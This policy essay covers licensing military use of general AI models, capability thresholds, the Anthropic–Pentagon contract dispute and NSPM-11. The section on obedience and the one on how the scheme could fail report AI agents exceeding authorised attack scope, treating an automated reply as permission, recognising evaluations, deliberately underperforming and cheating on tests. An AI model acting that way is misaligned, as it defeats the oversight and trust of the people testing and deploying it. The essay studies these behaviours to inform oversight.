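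General benchmarks at least measure results. The AI commentator thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were nearly tied on Epoch AI's capability index in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts Astra 5.5 points ahead on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps. Neither score measures whether a model can distinguish a tank from a bus in the rain. An average can also hide a dangerous ability. GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol score almost the same on OpenAI's own version of the index, but OpenAI assigns them different risk levels for the ability to improve AI systems.

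Task length usually means the time a skilled person would need for the longest job a model can finish alone. In its hacking tests, Britain's AISI found that this length was doubling every few months and that recent models had exceeded the earlier trend. It also found that measured capability changes with how much computing testers allow, so a level based on task length would have to specify that amount.

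Long tasks matter for a maximum because they give an agent more chances to exceed its instructions. If the chance of doing so is *q* at each step, and the steps are independent, then over *n* steps

chance of at least one violation = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 1 percent for a 10-step task and 39 percent for a 500-step task. Task length matters much less for a model that only labels single images.

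Developers set danger thresholds for particular harms. OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, whose upper levels are High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's first at that level. Both GPT-6.2 models are also Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first released model that OpenAI rates High for self-improvement.

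OpenAI treats a model's capability level as a reason to restrict access. When it suspected that Astra might be Critical, it paused any internal work with the model if that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

Independent tests support the line between Critical models and weaker ones. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without deliberately planting a route for an attacker to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No security staff defended the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, so the result is better evidence of a large difference between models than of what they would achieve against a defended military network.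 Hacking thresholds also do not help predict whether a model will choose the wrong target or recommend escalation.

Gupta and Reddie want tests built for military tasks, each specifying the data, the measure of success, the conditions and the hardware. For target recognition, testers might measure how many targets a model finds, and how many of its identifications are correct, while its sensors degrade or an enemy interferes with them. They insist on testing what a model can do, since a model can answer questions about a weapon without being able to help build one.

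These military tests should predict performance on a licensed job better than any other scale, if the test conditions resemble those of the war. But the public examples are mostly research projects. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* offers a test for legal risk, moral harm and regional bias in military decisions. It would help assess a model that plans operations, but not one that identifies vehicles. An authority would probably need a military test for the minimum capability level and a dangerous-capability test for the maximum.

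### Are more capable models more obedient?

A maximum capability level would be less necessary if more capable models followed instructions more reliably. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports AISI's comparison of three OpenAI models in simulated security tests that limited what they were allowed to attack. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The filters that normally block such behaviour were off. Astra still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer.

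OpenAI concluded from its own tests that Astra was better behaved than Sol. It had both models repeat the last stage of 54,218 real coding tasks in simulation, and its monitor flagged seriously unauthorised behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a test the company designed after the Hugging Face breach, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while Sol, without safeguards, did so in 48 percent of cases.

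In AISI tests described in OpenAI's system card, explicit instructions greatly reduced how often Astra exceeded its scope. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. AISI reported a much higher rate, 29.2 percent, later in September, perhaps because the two figures cover different runs or different behaviour.

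The two organisations tested different situations, but a model can also be better behaved and more dangerous at the same time, because

chance of a completed violation = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

The authority should base its maximum on completed violations rather than attempts, because completed violations do the damage. Suppose an old model attempts a violation in 20 percent of runs and succeeds in a tenth of those attempts, so it completes a violation in 2 percent of runs. If a new model makes half as many attempts but succeeds in 60 percent of them, it completes a violation in 6 percent of runs. Greater skill may not explain AISI's result, however, since the institute found that Astra also engaged in unauthorised activity more often.

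Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. So if a licence requires an agent to ask permission before acting, it must also require that a person answers the request.

Models have also exceeded their limits outside simulations. After an incident in July 2026 that affected real people and organisations, AISI reviewed 122 runs of its hacking tests and found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 35 runs. Most of the 19 came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, which shows how much one agent can do before anyone stops it but makes the counts an unreliable way to compare the two models.

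### A worked grid

The grid below is an illustration, and no government is known to use one like it. It applies only to general models, and it assigns each to one of three levels by what it can do without safeguards:

- **Level 1:** the model handles short tasks but cannot operate other software for long without help.
- **Level 2:** it can work alone for hours with other software but cannot break into a well-protected test network.
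- **Level 3:** it can break into such a network without guidance, or testers cannot rule this out.

Judging by the Zero Energy results, GPT-5.6 Sol would probably be at Level 2 and GPT-6 Astra at Level 3. A "permitted" use needs only the ordinary approval for software, while a "licensed" use also needs a full licence, with reliability tests.

| Use | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
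| Logistics (forecasting needs and preparing supply orders) | Permitted: staff can correct a bad order | Permitted: staff approve orders, and the model can reach only supply software | Licensed: the model could use supply software to reach other networks |
| Target ranking (sorting vehicles for people to check) | Prohibited: too weak to reconcile conflicting reports | Licensed: reviewers can catch errors, and limits on area and volume contain the rest | Licensed only in isolation: the model reads images and writes to one list |
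| Weapon control (choosing among vehicles in a small area) | Prohibited: too weak to handle surprises, with no time for correction | Licensed: the drone needs a recall link, a time limit and a separate barrier at the boundary | Prohibited: the model might get round its own barriers |
| Nuclear warning (judging whether an attack is under way) | Prohibited: no time to correct a catastrophic error | Prohibited: the same, and no feasible test could show the risk is low enough | Prohibited: the same, and the model might also interfere with other warning systems |

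The cells for weapon control are the most debatable. Little public evidence shows that a general model can control a weapon reliably, so perhaps no Level 2 model would pass the licence's tests. At Level 3, a critic could argue that a drone with no network connection gives the model nothing to break into. If the barrier were a physically separate device that the model could not alter, a licence might be reasonable at Level 3 too.

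The Level 1 column could also be too strict, because some short targeting tasks may suit a weak model. An authority could allow exceptions for a model that passes the military test. It should be much more reluctant to allow them in the Level 3 column, because an ordinary test of the job would not reveal the danger there.

### When a model moves up a level

Suppose an army uses a Level 2 model for logistics, target ranking and weapon control. The supplier then releases an updated model that makes half as many mistakes with vehicles but also breaks into the test network, which moves it to Level 3.

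The logistics office can no longer install the update with ordinary approval, so it must apply for a licence or keep the old version. The army needs a new licence for target ranking anyway because the model has changed, but now it must also isolate the system. The update could be worth that effort, because the old licence allowed for six civilian vehicles on the list over 60 days and the update would cut that to three. The drones must keep the old model because weapon control is prohibited at Level 3. Nuclear warning remains prohibited.

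A model that is better at defeating barriers may be barred from flying the drone even if it is also more accurate, which an officer might find absurd. Greater accuracy reduces the number of ordinary mistakes, but the ability to defeat barriers makes the worst failure more serious. The army would also need a contract that let it keep the old version. Otherwise, a supplier could force it to choose between an ineligible model and no model.

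The supplier might train the model to refuse hacking requests and then ask the authority to return it to Level 2. The authority should say no, because users or attackers may get round such training. In early tests, the GPT-6.2 models resisted attempts to get round their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra had, and OpenAI had to adjust them. The authority can count safeguards in favour of a licence without changing the model's level.

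### How the scheme could fail

Benchmarks saturate when the best models reach the top score and the test can no longer separate them. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat it in all 12 attempts. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a maximum, but not by how much. OpenAI's scale has a similar limit. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are both rated Critical despite their different scores on browser flaws, and thezvi points out there is no higher level to test for.

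Models may also recognise tests and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 percent of samples at one setting and 51 percent at a higher one. Apollo concluded that low rates of bad behaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. In thezvi's view, GPT-6.2 Astra may have deliberately underperformed without prompting in biological tests, where OpenAI measured little progress but one outside evaluator found large improvements. That is a guess, since different tests can disagree for other reasons.

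For a maximum capability limit, the greater danger is a score that is too low because the model deliberately underperformed. A model can hide an ability but cannot demonstrate one it lacks, so a high score on a hacking test is much stronger evidence than a low one. The authority should therefore assign the highest level that testers cannot rule out. For a minimum, the greater danger is a score that is too high because the model cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked models about their own cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that some may have misunderstood the rules. Either way, testers have to check how the model got its answers before they trust its score.

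Several permitted models can together be as capable as a forbidden one. If an agent has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a network, 20 independent agents have an 88 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The chance is lower for copies of one model because they share weaknesses, although they can raise it by sharing discoveries. The roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack communicated during it. If two offices each installed a Level 2 model and connected them, they could create a Level 3 system that nobody had applied for. The authority should assess the combination as one system, and military networks should block messages between models unless a licence allows them.

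A classified version of a model can differ from the public one in its safeguards, training data and tools. Even civilian customers don't all get the same system. OpenAI planned to offer the GPT-6.2 Astra settings with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small, separately approved group at launch. Public scores can help the authority decide which models to examine first, but it should set a model's capability level by testing the version that will run on the classified network, including with its safeguards off.

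Lobbying is harder to test for. Gupta and Reddie describe an American export rule of January 2025 that used thresholds for chips and training compute. Within four months, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule, citing burdens on industry and harm to diplomatic relations. In December 2025 the administration allowed sales of advanced chips to approved Chinese customers for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that the government had never defined the military harm it wanted to prevent, so nobody had to show that the harm had become less likely.

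Capability levels would invite the same pressure. A supplier whose model scored just above the maximum could lobby for a higher limit or for a test that gave the model a lower score. Gupta and Reddie accept that developers can train for military benchmarks and that people will contest what the benchmarks include. The authority could reduce the pressure by stating which harm each limit prevents and requiring evidence about that harm before anyone changes the limit.

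### Would a rule on use be enough?

Most governments that restrict general AI start by restricting how it is used. Schwab and colleagues studied mainly civilian rules in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Prohibitions there addressed uses nearly four times as often as capabilities. Schwab and colleagues object that enforcement of use-based rules has to wait for harm. This is less of a problem inside an armed force, where the authority can refuse a connection before anyone uses it.

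With a rule based only on use, nobody has to agree on a benchmark, and suppliers have no score to dispute. Such a rule would cover the small drone models in Ukraine, which a limit on frontier capability would miss. It would also be enough for nuclear warning, where the answer in the grid is the same at every capability level.

A minimum capability level adds little to such a rule if the use already needs a licence. A model too weak to rank targets should fail the licence's reliability tests, so the minimum would mainly save testers from examining models with little chance of passing.

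The maximum adds more because it covers dangers outside the job. Testers could give a logistics model thousands of supply orders without discovering that it can break into other networks. Schwab and colleagues make the related point that one model serves many purposes and no single application reveals all its dangerous abilities. A rule that permitted logistics for every model would miss such abilities, whereas the grid requires a licence at Level 3. The advantage is smaller for a model that can only read images and write to one list, because this isolation already limits what it can reach.

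Finding a dangerous capability is useful only if someone acts on the finding. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies they studied had the power to act on their results. Under a capability rule, a model that exceeded the maximum level should automatically lose any permission that depended on a lower level, until the authority reviewed it.

A simpler scheme would keep the rules on use and add a single capability limit. Any model that could break into a well-protected network would need isolation or a licence, even for office work. This would remove most arguments about where one level ends and the next begins, but it would cover a lot of ordinary software. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI sells for everyday tasks, is already Critical for cybersecurity. A chatbot that drafts reports could still be used without a licence if it ran in isolation and could only return text.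 An assistant that also sends emails, edits databases and places orders would need a licence, although those functions save staff the most time.

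## Who should draw the line: the company, the executive or the legislature?

A licence and a capability scale both need someone with the authority to set limits and refuse applications. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over that authority, first in private emails and then in court. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits on the military's use of its model, but the Pentagon would not let a supplier set any limit beyond the law.

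### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's terms had fewer restrictions than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat those limits as a security problem at the time. It gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

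That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

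On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's position a general rule by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in any department contract to buy AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the second threat treated the company as essential to national security, not as a danger to it.

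Amodei refused in public on 26 February. He accepted that the government makes military decisions, but said that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

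The accusation had some basis. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. The judge found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operations. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

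### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a separate court. The first law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Lin struck down the designation under that law. She ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a chance to respond beforehand and gone beyond what the statute allows.

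Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

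The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority treated training a model not to perform certain tasks as a way of manipulating it. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but based their decision "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

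The two rulings can both stand because they interpret different statutes. They also focus on different stages of a model's lifecycle. Judge Lin considered a model the Pentagon already had, whose two disputed limits existed only in a contract. The appeals court was worried about what a supplier might train into a model, a concern that applies to the next version even if the current one proves harmless.

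The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. Government lawyers replied that models are too opaque for anyone to check fully. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes them describing AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque". If they are right, the problem applies to every supplier's models, and it is also a reason to doubt the Pentagon's own tests as evidence that a model is safe to connect to weapons.

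On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This is a serious concern, because the big AI developers all train their models to refuse some requests. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its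 contractors' defence work, though not out of the rest of the government.

### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The extracts OpenAI published allow use for all lawful purposes, then add limits that mostly refer to existing rules. For example, the Pentagon may not use the models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract fixes those rules as they stood when it signed. If a court disagreed, the Pentagon could loosen the limit by rewriting its own policy. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he had a commercial interest in criticizing a competitor that had just taken his customer.

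Less is public about the terms that Google and xAI accepted. Hegseth's January order covered any contract for AI services, so their contracts presumably contain the "any lawful use" clause too. He told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised the company's concerns.

Anthropic's two limits were narrower than the publicity made them seem. Claude helped propose and rank targets in Iran. This apparently breached neither limit, because a person approved each strike.

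### What NSPM-11 changed

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, answered part of the dispute. The White House text sets out four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies should give staff the most advanced models without delay.
- **Adaptation:** they should use commercial and open-source models from many suppliers, and customise them where necessary.
- **Assurance:** AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them.
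- **Accountability:** commanders and agency heads answer for lawful use, and agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

Under the assurance pillar, agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade a system that troops depend on. A company may not materially modify the system without the government's knowledge and approval, and a licensing scheme would need the same rule. In a war, it is also reasonable to forbid a supplier from holding a remote off switch, as long as someone in the government holds one.

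It is less clear whether the clause forbids contract limits like Anthropic's, which gave the company no technical means of stopping anything. Agencies will mostly decide whether it does. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum, including when the company is a subcontractor. An agency head can waive this requirement for up to a year, for reasons such as testing or a critical mission, but must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

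The memorandum defines its technical terms more carefully than most policies do. For example, it defines "controllability" as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. But it sets no acceptable failure rate and gives nobody outside the national security agencies the power to check their results.

Besides the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, a classified annex and a policy for governing AI in national security systems were due within 90 days. There is no clear public evidence that the governance policy was issued. If it wasn't, there is a gap, because the memorandum cancelled the 2024 framework immediately.

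The documents due within 120 days, by 3 October, are harder to trace. Standard testing methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risks both had to go to White House officials before publication, and parts may be secret, so it is hard to tell from the lack of public information whether agencies finished them.

The contract templates that the Pentagon issued on 20 October implement an earlier White House order, not NSPM-11. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* describes them as a way to enforce the administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Some of the related disclosures would still be useful to a licensing authority. For instance, a company that resells another developer's model may have to reveal any filters, hidden instructions or extra training it has added.

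In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials disagree about how much the memorandum, NSPM-11, changed. Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, sees a new approach to trust. The Biden administration sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, whereas NSPM-11 brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of the contract. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon under Biden, finds "more continuity than change" because both Biden and Trump made human commanders accountable. He also doubts whether this White House will carry out the memorandum.

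Nguyen is right that testing has moved, and Horowitz is right about the chain of command. There is less continuity in the limits on use, because nothing public has replaced the 2024 framework's restrictions. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting "cautious governance first" to putting speed of adoption first, which fits the change in limits better than continuity does. A strict governance policy could still prove Horowitz right about limits too.

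### What "lawful" leaves open

An "any lawful use" clause rules out illegal uses, such as a deliberate attack on civilians, but it permits any use that no law addresses.

American agencies can buy some kinds of personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A human analyst might use that data to study a few people, but a general model could combine it with public posts and other legally obtained records to build profiles of millions. Officials could truthfully call this surveillance lawful because Congress has never decided whether to allow it.

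American law doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can change Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, by itself. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from soldiers and to avoid excessive civilian harm, but it does not specify how often a machine may be wrong.

The same clause also leaves open who decides what is lawful. In practice the executive's own lawyers usually decide, and their opinions are often secret. Nguyen thinks that the memorandum leaves this unresolved and that Congress should settle it.

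A licence would reverse the default, because a use that no law addresses would stay off limits until someone approved it.

### The case for each authority

A company knows its model better than anyone else does. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from an understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A company can also refuse before any official's career depends on the system. Its case is strongest when the limit is technical. An air force would be foolish to exceed the load that an aircraft manufacturer says a wing can bear, even if it had the legal right to do so. The limit on autonomous warfare was mostly technical, and a better model could have made it unnecessary. The company's case is weaker for the limit on surveillance, which also depended on Amodei's view of what the law should cover, because he was not elected to decide that.

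Writing for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) makes the opposing case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty that follows when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". The real-time phone calls that Michael described would be a good example, since a commander under missile attack cannot wait for an executive in San Francisco. This is a reason to settle the limits before deployment, as a licence would.

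A company's limits are hard to enforce because the company may not see how the customer uses its model, and the customer can change suppliers.

The executive has a stronger claim to decide how troops use a model. It is responsible for the result, sees secret intelligence and can act within hours. But it wants the systems it would be licensing. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the division that helps teach these principles had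 filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

Punishing a supplier for criticism makes self-licensing riskier. The next company that finds a fault in its model may keep quiet to protect itself, and the Pentagon would lose a warning that its own testers might not be able to provide.

A legislature can set limits that the next president cannot cancel alone. The wording of the law mattered in the two court cases, where Anthropic won under a law that referred to "an adversary" and lost under one that referred to "any person". But legislatures are slow, and Congress had still not passed its proposed rules on military AI in early December 2026. Individual members can only ask questions. A letter from Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) gave the Pentagon until 26 June to explain how a rewritten directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American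 troops, but it could not delay an approval. He warned that allies might withdraw access to bases or airspace after an accident, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system.

Courts can review how the government treats a supplier, but they can rarely review how it fights. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the ban on Anthropic while the case continued. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reluctance to take on "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Judges who are reluctant to intervene in procurement are unlikely to review the military's choice of targets. Neither court had to decide whether Claude could safely control a weapon. NSPM-11 states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so someone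 harmed because an agency ignored its testing duties could not sue under it.

These strengths suggest dividing the work:

| Decision | Who should make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which uses to prohibit | The legislature | A later president cannot cancel the ban alone |
| Whether a system qualifies for a licence | A body outside the programme | Its staff gain nothing by approving it |
| Whether to order a strike within the licence | The commander | The commander has the latest facts and answers for the result |
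| Whether to sell a model | The company | It can refuse work that it thinks the model cannot do |
| Whether officials punished a supplier or whistleblower illegally | The courts | They can demand evidence from both sides |

The company should also have a legal duty to tell the licensing body about known faults, whether or not the customer asks.

### Could an independent body license military AI?

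No country is known to have an independent body that licenses military AI, but several have given outsiders authority over other secret work. In Britain, a minister's warrant to intercept communications normally needs the approval of a judicial commissioner, who sees the secret evidence. In an emergency the minister can act first, and the commissioner reviews the decision within three working days. Britain's Military Aviation Authority, created in 2010 after the Nimrod inquiry, is part of the defence ministry but separate from the people who fly the aircraft.

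American examples show how such bodies can be weak. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews secret surveillance requests, usually hears only from the government and approves the great majority of them. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board employs experts with security clearances to inspect nuclear weapons sites, but it can only make recommendations, which the energy secretary may reject. A licensing body for AI would need the power to refuse applications, and it should assign someone on its staff to argue against each one.

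The licensing body's workload depends on which projects need a licence. Suppose a team of five takes three months to review one system. Reviewing all 300 Pentagon projects once a year would take 75 teams, or 375 people. If only projects that inform or direct the use of force needed a licence, and there were 30 of them, about 38 people would be enough. But if each of those 30 systems got a new model three times a year, and each change required a full review, the body would need about 113 people. Three-month reviews would also conflict with the Pentagon's aim of deploying models within 30 days of their release.

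Qualified reviewers would be hard to find. They need to understand both frontier models and military operations, and most people who do work for the suppliers or the armed forces. The body could bar reviewers from cases involving a recent employer, pay closer to industry salaries and use the AI test range that NSPM-11 calls for. It would also need access to network logs, because otherwise it could review only the systems that someone had chosen to declare.

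The president might be the biggest obstacle to an independent licensing body. Trump has dismissed members of several independent agencies, so fixed terms may offer little protection. Congress could instead protect the body's decisions by barring the Pentagon from spending money on certain uses without a licence. A president might object that this interferes with the role of commander-in-chief. The objection would be weaker if the body approved systems before deployment and had no say in individual orders.

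Congress could also let the president override a refusal for 30 days, with a signed explanation to the defence committees. A president could abuse that power by renewing the override every month, so any extension should require a vote.

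## What do limits cost in speed, and what does speed cost?

Reviewing a system before deployment takes time, and the Pentagon's leaders think the United States has little to spare. People who argue about this often use "speed" for three different things. Fielding speed is how soon troops can use a new model after its developer releases it. Combat speed is how quickly a force gets from noticing something to acting on it. Decision time is how long leaders have to decide in a crisis.

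According to CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, AI shortens military decisions from days to minutes. A slower approval process for new models need not slow decisions in combat, because an army that spends two months testing a new model can still plan in minutes with the model it already has.

| Limit | Fielding speed | Combat speed | Leaders' decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
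| Two months of tests before a new model replaces an old one | Two months slower | Stays at the old model's level | Unchanged |
| A cap of 100 targets a day | Unchanged | Slower | Unchanged, or longer for the enemy's leaders |
| A second sensor must confirm a nuclear warning | Unchanged | Unchanged in conventional war | Shorter by the length of the check, but with better information |
| No launch on warning | Unchanged | Slower nuclear response | Longer |

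Speed in combat matters most against incoming missiles and drone swarms. Breaking Defense suggests that a Pentagon project called Swarm Forge may develop AI to coordinate defences against them faster than people could. Requiring a person to approve each shot would slow the response, perhaps fatally, but a licence would not, because the authority would grant it before the battle.

Faster combat can also leave the other side less time to decide. If one country could destroy another's command posts in an hour instead of a week, the second country's leaders would have less than an hour to judge whether their nuclear forces were next.

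### The official case for speed

In an AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth argued for fielding AI quickly. The strategy commits the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, to treating military AI as a race. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. He gave no estimate of either risk.

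Hegseth ordered the department's chief digital and AI officer to agree on a schedule with suppliers that would let troops have the latest models within 30 days of public release. This was to be a main criterion for buying models. Hegseth's wording only requires a schedule that "enables" deployment, although Kane and Chaudhry call the rule a mandate to deploy. An official could comply and still hold back a model that failed its tests. Hegseth didn't specify what should happen if the tests were unfinished on day 30.

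The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth counted testing, certification and permission to operate on a network among the "blockers". In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The board could presumably waive a licence required only by Pentagon policy, but not one required by law.

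Other incentives favour speed. The AI office ranks many of the department's AI projects by speed and impact. Anyone who refuses the office's requests for data must justify the refusal within seven days, and an exercise that does not meaningfully use AI may lose funding.

There are good reasons to hurry. If freely downloadable models trail the best ones by about four months, as Epoch AI found, an approval process that takes a year could leave soldiers with a weaker model than their enemy can download. Delay can also make a system less safe. In the earlier example of an army that ranks vehicles for attack, an update cut the number of civilian vehicles on the list from six to three over 60 days. If the army first spent 60 days testing whether the update had introduced a worse fault, three more civilian vehicles would reach reviewers in the meantime.

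Supporters of speed also argue that delay weakens deterrence. According to the Department of War memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, which put all drone and robot programmes under one office, adversaries together build millions of uncrewed systems a year, while the United States has been slow to field them. War on the Rocks' *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (2025) compares failing to adapt to AI agents with sending horse cavalry against tanks. Two of its three writers are executives at Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon, and they declare that interest.

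Drone output is evidence of what factories can produce, but it doesn't show that fielding a general model a few months sooner would deter an attack. The comparison with cavalry holds only if the AI agents work.

The evidence that delay leads to deaths is stronger for equipment with a track record than for a newly released AI model, which has none. In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq made an urgent request for nearly 1,200 vehicles designed to survive roadside bombs, but the Pentagon did not make buying them a top priority until 2007. Researchers have disagreed about how many lives the vehicles saved, but other armies had used similar designs for decades, so the Pentagon did not need two years to find out whether they worked.

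### Project Agincourt and the new command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots across the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, as quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Project Agincourt, led by Owen West and Max Strasiser, has a year to prepare for the command. It will bring troops, engineers and companies together and move spending decisions closer to front-line units. Hegseth takes this approach from Ukraine. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, he thinks the lesson from Ukraine is the need for a system built to adapt, whatever type of drone it uses.

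Many of these machines will run narrower AI, but general models may be used too, since West and Strasiser count America's "lead in super intelligence" among the strengths they intend to use, according to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*.

On 30 November the two men set deadlines, which appear in Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

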